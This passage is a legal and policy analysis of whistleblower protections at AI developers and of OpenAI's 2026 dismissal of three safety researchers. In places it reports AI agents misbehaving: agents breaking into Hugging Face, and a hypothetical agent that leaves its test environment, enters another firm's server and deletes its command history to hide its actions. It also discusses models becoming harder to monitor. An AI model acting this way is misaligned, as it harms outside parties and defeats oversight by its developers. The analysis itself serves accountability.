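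After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the intrusion did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law's reporting rules, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. An OpenAI employee who had told the state that the company was late in reporting the break-in might therefore have been wrong about the law, but she would still have been protected if her mistake was reasonable.

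### What Congress might displace

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish information, report incidents and accept outside audits. In return, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas, while keeping laws that apply to everyone, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets, and lists no whistleblower section.

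Section 1102.5 would survive, because it applies to all industries. It also covers breaches of federal law, so a Californian employee could report a developer for breaking the FRONTIER Act much as she can now for breaking SB 53. She might have more to report, because the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It is harder to predict whether the protection for covered employees would survive. A ban on retaliation is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports, but a developer could argue that it is part of a scheme that Congress meant to replace.

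The bill is still changing. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version is more likely to matter now that Democrats have won both chambers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, did include whistleblower protections, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026), but its sponsors later split it into separate bills.

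The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the federal bill that would help insiders most directly. Senators introduced it on 15 May 2025 and sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a company's inadequate response to a specific danger. That would cover most of the people SB 53 leaves out. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according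 to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). Like SB 53, the bill wouldn't give anyone access to files.

### Giving trade secrets to officials and lawyers

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, in force since 2016, applies to every AI developer in the United States. It gives people immunity from civil and criminal trade-secret claims, under federal and state law, if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. They can also include a secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't mention it in its confidentiality agreements can lose the right to extra damages and legal fees.

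The immunity has three limits that matter at an AI developer. It doesn't prevent the company from firing the person. It requires a suspected breach of law, so it may not protect a covered employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger under SB 53, though she could argue that suing her would be retaliation. Congress also specified that it doesn't excuse acts that are otherwise illegal, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so it doesn't cover guessing a colleague's password to get a test result.

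The person claiming the immunity may have to prove that they qualify. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case on immunity grounds at the outset, because the court did not yet have evidence that the employee met the conditions.

### Europe's rules on getting and sharing secrets

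European law deals more directly with how a whistleblower obtained information. Under the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, a person who makes a protected report is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information unless doing so was a crime in itself. According to the directive's preamble, this protection should cover acts such as copying documents or removing them from the premises in breach of contract, reading a colleague's emails, and opening files that the person doesn't normally use for work. The preamble lists hacking and physical trespass as examples of crimes that national law can still punish.

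The directive protects contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. The directive's main weakness is that it covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety and data protection, including acts that defeat a rule's purpose, and not dangers that no EU rule addresses. Countries may go further. In Ireland, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, the law also protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

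Under EU law, disclosing a trade secret in a report is lawful if the report meets the whistleblower directive's conditions. The 2016 directive on trade secrets requires courts to reject a company's claim against a person who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Courts must also reject claims against workers who disclosed a secret to their representatives, if the representatives needed it to do their job. A German engineer could therefore take a log to her works council, whose members have their own duty of confidence. US law has no general equivalent for workers who disclose a trade secret to their union.

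Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, so for more than eight months insiders could use it to report breaches of the Act without the directive's protection, unless their report also concerned another area the directive covered. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the directive now covers insiders who report a failure to do either.

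### Keeping a copy

US courts treat taking a document separately from reporting what is in it, and they have ruled both for and against employees who took documents. The leading cases concern discrimination, not safety, but they too involved an employee who needed evidence and an employer with a confidentiality policy. The handling of sensitive information is also at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the researchers mishandled such information, while they say it punished them for being outspoken about safety.

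| Case | How the employee got the files | What happened to them | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (Ninth Circuit, 1996) | He searched his supervisor's office after losing a promotion | He showed them to a colleague | Age-discrimination law did not protect the search |
| *Kempcke v. Monsanto* (Eighth Circuit, 1998) | He came across them on a computer the company had issued to him | He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them | The court revived his retaliation claim |
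| *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (Sixth Circuit, 2008) | She had them at home for her work | She sent them to her lawyers in an equal-pay case | The law did not protect her |
| *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2010) | She copied about 1,800 pages that she could open as a personnel executive | Her lawyer used one document to question a witness | The company could punish the copying, but not the lawyer's use of the document |

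In *Niswander*, the files were confidential insurance claims that had nothing to do with pay. Kathy Niswander sent them to her lawyers because she thought they would help her remember incidents of retaliation. The Sixth Circuit weighed six factors: how she got the documents, whom she gave them to, what was in them, why she handed them over, how broad the privacy policy was, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating the policy. She had obtained the files honestly and given them only to her lawyers. But she didn't need customers' records to remember the incidents, and she could have made notes instead.

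Joyce Quinlan's documents did matter to her case. They included a performance appraisal of the man Curtiss-Wright had promoted over her. The New Jersey court used a similar list of factors but also considered the effect on the state's policy against discrimination, and it reinstated the jury's verdict that the company had retaliated. The ruling doesn't protect all copying, though. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the same court let prosecutors charge a school-board clerk with theft for taking hundreds of confidential documents to support her own lawsuit.

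A San Diego case is closer to a safety report. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, copied files that he believed showed wrongdoing and reported to regulators. The bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge declined to throw out his defence that public policy protects whistleblowers who take documents reasonably, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

An AI developer's employee is on much safer legal ground with a file she came across through ordinary access than with one she went searching for. It also helps if she sends it only to a lawyer or an official, and if she takes one log instead of a whole directory. The hardest *Niswander* question for her is whether she could have preserved the evidence another way, because in most cases she can write down the file's name, location and date and let an investigator demand the original. That works only if the original survives.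 SB 53 requires developers that publish a document with redactions to keep the unredacted text for five years, so she seldom has a good reason to copy a risk report. It has no similar rule for raw logs, which a company may delete on a schedule.

### What counts as a reasonable belief

Nearly all of these protections require a reasonable belief, or something close to it, so a whistleblower can be wrong and still meet the standard. In US cases on financial whistleblowers, judges ask whether the whistleblower actually believed the conduct was unlawful, and whether a reasonable person with the same training and experience would have believed it in the same circumstances.

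The Fifth Circuit applied this test in *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), in which employees of a funeral company had complained about its accounts. One of them was a certified accountant, so the court judged her belief by the standard of an accounting expert, and she lost. An employee without accounting training might have had a stronger claim based on the same belief.

The test would favour people without specialist training in AI. If a log showed a model hiding its actions from a monitor, an employee in the legal department might reasonably conclude that the company had failed to report an incident. A safety researcher would be expected to check whether the log came from a test designed to provoke that behaviour, which SB 53 does not count as an incident. The law thus already protects non-specialists who misread safety information, provided their mistakes are honest and sensible.

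SB 53 protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only when they come from covered employees, and a court would hold most of these employees to an expert's standard. They would have to show reasonable cause to believe in a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a field where experts disagree about the odds. EU law is a little more lenient because it considers the circumstances and the information available to the person at the time. No court appears to have applied either test to an AI risk yet.

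### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

Company policies can fill some of these gaps, because an employer can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, four months after the open letter on the right to warn. The policy provides an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI handles complaints about breaches of the framework through the same policy and promises to investigate them. Earlier in 2024 OpenAI had said it would stop using non-disparagement clauses in its exit papers and would not enforce the old ones.

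Anthropic's commitments mainly concern its own safety policy. It promises that reports can go to someone independent of the officer in charge of that policy, which is an advantage when the report is about that officer. Its promise about non-disparagement clauses is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only safety concerns.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Legal and company-policy concerns, including the Preparedness Framework | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a general forum for other concerns |
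| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient outside the chain of command | Not a published feature of the framework | Yes, at least one |
| Right to see more information in order to check a concern | No | No |
| Permission to copy evidence | None published | None published |

The lack of any rule on copying matters most in the kind of dispute described above. At very little expense, either company could adopt a rule letting an employee preserve a log in a sealed internal archive that her manager cannot open or delete. She would then no longer need a private copy, and the company would have a much stronger case against anyone who made one anyway.

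### An engineer and an open folder

Suppose an infrastructure engineer at a developer in San Francisco opens an unredacted incident log while looking for storage settings in a shared folder. The log shows that two months earlier an agent left its test environment, entered another company's server and deleted its command history. Nobody was hurt. The developer has since published a report stating that no test run left its environment. The engineer isn't on the safety team, and the company had left the folder open to all staff by accident. If the company had locked the folder, none of the laws in this section would have entitled her to see the log.

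The employee probably did not commit a federal crime by opening the file, because her login gave her access to the folder. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that someone exceeds authorised access to a computer only by getting into areas that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The company could still discipline her for reading on after she realised what the file was.

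In California, the false statement helps her case most. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if she reasonably thinks this one qualifies, the protection available to any employee covers her report. Without the statement, her position would be much worse, because the state's view of the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that a break-in without injuries is not a reportable incident. She could argue that deleting the command history was deception that increased the catastrophic risk, or that her work on the servers makes her a covered employee, but both arguments are uncertain.

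| What she does | California | US federal law | EU law, if she works in Dublin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the false statement to an official | Protected if her belief is reasonable, though she should be careful with trade secrets | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no AI law against firing her | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act, such as an unreported serious incident |
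| Reports only that the agent is dangerous | Protected only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | The pending whistleblower bill might protect her | Outside the directive, but Irish law may protect her |
| Downloads the log | A court would weigh her reasons and her alternatives, and state computer-crime law can reach copying without permission | The immunity covers disclosure to an official or lawyer, not an unlawful taking | No liability for copying a file that she could lawfully open, if she makes a protected report |
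| Shows it to an outside assessor | Not protected by SB 53 | No immunity, unless the assessor is acting for an official or her lawyer | Not clearly protected, since an assessor is not a reporting authority |
| Gives it to a journalist | Not protected by SB 53 | No immunity | Protected if official reports have failed, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing |

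California's list of people who may receive a protected report does not include outside assessors such as METR, which is awkward for developers that want their staff to talk to them. Anthropic encourages its employees to do so, but this permission is not a legal right, and the company can withdraw it. California could fix this by adding approved assessors to the list.

In San Francisco, her safest course is to close the file, write down its name, location, date and what she remembers of it, and call a lawyer before she tells a manager. Federal law lets her tell the lawyer in confidence what the file contains, including trade secrets, as long as she does so to report a suspected breach of the law. The lawyer can then demand in writing that the company preserve the log. If the company deleted the log after receiving the demand, a court could tell the jury to assume it would have supported her.

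## The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

The most public dispute so far involved people whose jobs already gave them access to sensitive material. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on AI safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers call that explanation a pretext.

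### Two arguments inside OpenAI

Before joining OpenAI, the three had worked on a 2025 paper which argued that the reasoning a model writes out is a rare chance to catch misbehaviour, and that companies should preserve it. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why its newest Astra models had become harder to monitor, Balesni tested models for misalignment, and Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing.

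The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It describes two arguments in the summer of 2026, one of them about how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the technical contact for it. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

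The other argument was about new model designs that could think for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt.

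As METR's contractor, Greenblatt was entitled to read the Hugging Face logs, but he was also an outside critic of a kind of design that OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep secret. An employee could therefore have permission to discuss the logs with him but not designs of that kind.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but shared the worry about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see his Signal chats. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing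 messages.

A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them. They say that they never received a written explanation, and the reasons they heard were different:

- Korbak says he heard that it was because of how he communicated with METR, with no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.
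- Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property.
- Wang says she heard that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

Wang's case differs from the other two because it doesn't obviously involve an outsider. She says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that nearly a year earlier she had asked IT to remove it. IT didn't, and her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and shared the contents with nobody.

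Greenblatt denies having leaked confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals when Huo asked.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the leak and said the story had damaged their efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits to such designs. They pointed out that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR inquiry while the inquiry was under way. They mentioned a rumour inside the company about a shared "board-level memo", which they said nobody had raised with them.

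In their letter, Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside assessors, avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and keep its researchers in open contact with outside safety groups. As part of the last recommendation, they asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that it doesn't usually discuss individual employment matters. It told NPR (Huo) that the three had broken its policies more than once and not only in their work with the outside evaluator. A research leader had already said in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Later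 in October, the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did they give confidential information to outsiders? | Never | They mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" |
| Was it acceptable to use Signal? | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but that was not the only reason |
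| Did they have permission for their outside contacts? | Yes. METR was Korbak's job, and senior people supported Balesni's work | No detailed public answer |
| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem. It has not said what was |
| Did their safety advocacy play a part? | Yes | No |

Neither side disputes that the three had legitimate access to a great deal of information, that Korbak was the contact for METR, or that he and Balesni used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, who received it, which rule each of them broke, or whether all three did the same thing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story from 9 October, also noted that the company gave no more detail.

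A company has decent reasons to say little in public, since employees have a right to some privacy and describing a leaked secret can confirm it. Neither reason explains why OpenAI would not give the researchers themselves a written account. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly and predicted that it wouldn't.

### The letter from Congress

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Their 11 sets of questions covered what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November.

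OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. Rep. Greg Casar's office had already complained about OpenAI's "unwillingness" to provide what an earlier letter requested.

For now the members can only ask, but Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the inquiry's findings. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion might also reveal internal records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's criticism of an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, and the treatment of staff who objected could be relevant to that criticism.

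### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

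Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI gave him an official warning for a memo he sent to the board after a major security incident, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. In the memo, he argued that OpenAI was not protecting its models and methods well enough against espionage. The main official reason for his dismissal was a different document, a set of brainstormed ideas he had shared with outside researchers six months before. But according to *OpenAI #8*, he says the company told him that the security memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure.

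If Aschenbrenner's account is right, an employee who breaks a rule can still suffer retaliation by being punished more harshly than a less troublesome employee would have been. The same could be true of the 2026 dismissals. Even if OpenAI showed that Korbak had sent a message he shouldn't have, it would have to explain why it dismissed him instead of warning him.

The two cases together are modest evidence of a pattern. In both, OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for mishandling information, and the researchers called this a pretext. But a company that was simply strict about outside contacts would have the same record, and safety researchers have more outside contacts than most employees.

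### Seeing, keeping and passing on

Need-to-know access rules would not have prevented this dispute. Korbak needed the logs to help METR, and he needed to know how Astra worked to find out why it had become harder to monitor. Wang's access to the inbox comes closest to a dispute about what someone was allowed to see. She still had access after she no longer needed it, a common lapse that access reviews are supposed to catch, and she says she caught it herself. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says it gave her. Perhaps it objected to something she did with what she read, but it hasn't said so, and she denies sharing anything.

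OpenAI objected partly because its staff had not kept copies of their messages, whereas employers usually object when staff do keep copies. Korbak's defence of disappearing messages is reasonable, since they protect a conversation if someone steals or hacks a phone. But they also remove evidence that a leak inquiry needs, and a security team will naturally become more suspicious if it finds them on a suspect's phone. The deleted messages can neither show a leak nor clear the researchers, though retained copies might have done one or the other.

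Most of the conflict was over passing information on. OpenAI wanted METR to learn only some things, and only through channels the company had approved. Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". That complaint is about the channel he used, so it could be valid even if he never revealed anything he shouldn't have.

Balesni's proposal shows why the content is difficult too. He says he removed the company's secrets before sharing it, but an outsider who knows that OpenAI's staff are suddenly keen to ban a certain design may guess that somebody there is working on it. METR trains its own staff to avoid revealing things in this way. But Greenblatt had written his proposal first, so Balesni's interest would not have told him much. Nobody can negotiate an industry-wide limit without revealing some interest in the subject, so a company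 that supports such talks has to accept a little disclosure of this kind.

### What the case can show about retaliation

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argues from the timing that OpenAI retaliated. Altman endorsed employee-like access for outside evaluators on 12 September. OpenAI's president later signed the White House accord, which commits companies to outside evaluation, and two days after that the company dismissed the man who had been METR's contact. The writers help AI whistleblowers and so are not neutral, but the sequence is still embarrassing for OpenAI.

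The timing of the dismissals is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because the leak inquiry began after a news story about a closely guarded design. The investigators suspected an outside safety researcher, and anyone looking for his source would start with the employees who talked to him most. These would mostly be safety staff worried about that design, so an honest inquiry could have picked the same three people as a vindictive one.

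OpenAI can also point to the criticism it had tolerated. thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of employees signed the pacing petition, and there is no sign that OpenAI dismissed anyone just for signing. But the three had also worked on the METR inquiry, the proposed limits on model design and the pacing campaign, so they had more influence than a typical critic.

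Balesni has suggested a third explanation, saying part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. This fits the public facts at least as well as the other two. Investigators under pressure could have mistaken a common security habit for concealment and an IT failure for snooping.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated comparable people. Its security staff interviewed others in the same inquiry. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders but had not pressed the company on safety, and they kept their jobs, retaliation would look much more likely. If OpenAI dismissed or disciplined such people too, its account would be more credible. A court would make much the same comparison under SB 53, although the researchers' conversations with METR would probably not count as protected reports.

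### The effect on other staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The claim is plausible, but it comes second-hand from someone with a grievance. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have stayed silent out of fear, or out of ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues' employment in public.

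At least some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were still willing to talk in November, when Axios reported their warnings, but they spoke anonymously. If the dismissals led staff to go to journalists instead of assessors, OpenAI would have made its own leaks worse. The company could check by comparing how many staff contact assessors or use its anonymous hotline before and after October, though the earlier figures would be small because there were so few outside projects before then.

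The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. It did not, and METR was among the four assessors it signed up in November. All three researchers still criticised those agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, according to thezvi.

The November terms are also the closest thing to new rules on outside contacts, but they bind the assessors. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It does not appear to have published the rules for staff that the researchers asked for.

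This arrangement is clear, but it discourages the people an assessor most needs to hear from. In the earlier example, ten employees each had a 10% chance of contacting an assessor in private. If that drops to 2% because they know OpenAI will join the conversation, the assessor's chance of hearing from at least one of them falls from 65% to 18%. The 2% is a guess, but people who have just watched three colleagues lose their jobs may well be that cautious.

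### Rules for talking to assessors

Every part of the dispute turned on something that OpenAI could have written down beforehand. Useful rules would cover at least the following:

1. The company names each outside person, the subjects that staff may discuss with them and the date when permission ends. Greenblatt could then have been on the list for the Hugging Face logs and not for model design.
2. It provides a channel that outsiders can use and that keeps messages for a fixed period, and it says plainly whether disappearing messages are allowed. Somebody outside the managers' chain of command holds the archive and opens it only for a specific inquiry.
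3. A named person answers doubtful questions in writing within a day or two. Balesni says he checked with his managers as he went along, and a written yes would have settled whether he had permission.
4. Any employee may contact an assessor privately about a safety concern, provided that the assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement. The exceptions, such as the details of a model's design, are few and specific.
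5. Nobody loses their job for opening something by mistake and reporting it promptly, and the company removes unwanted access within days of a request.
6. Before dismissing anyone, the company tells them in writing which rule they broke and how, and lets them reply to a reviewer who was not part of the inquiry. New rules don't apply to old conduct.

OpenAI would probably object most to the fourth, since a private conversation with an outsider looks like a leak. The second rule partly answers that objection, because the conversation would be private from the employee's managers but a record would exist if a secret later turned up in the press. An employee determined to leak would avoid the channel, as such people already avoid other controls.

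The fifth and sixth would place very little burden on OpenAI. It has already said that it will be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and a written rule would let an employee hold it to that. thezvi argued that reassurance is not enough, because OpenAI would have endorsed openness whatever it thought, so staff need a signal that would be hard to fake. A reviewer with the power to overturn a dismissal would provide such a signal.
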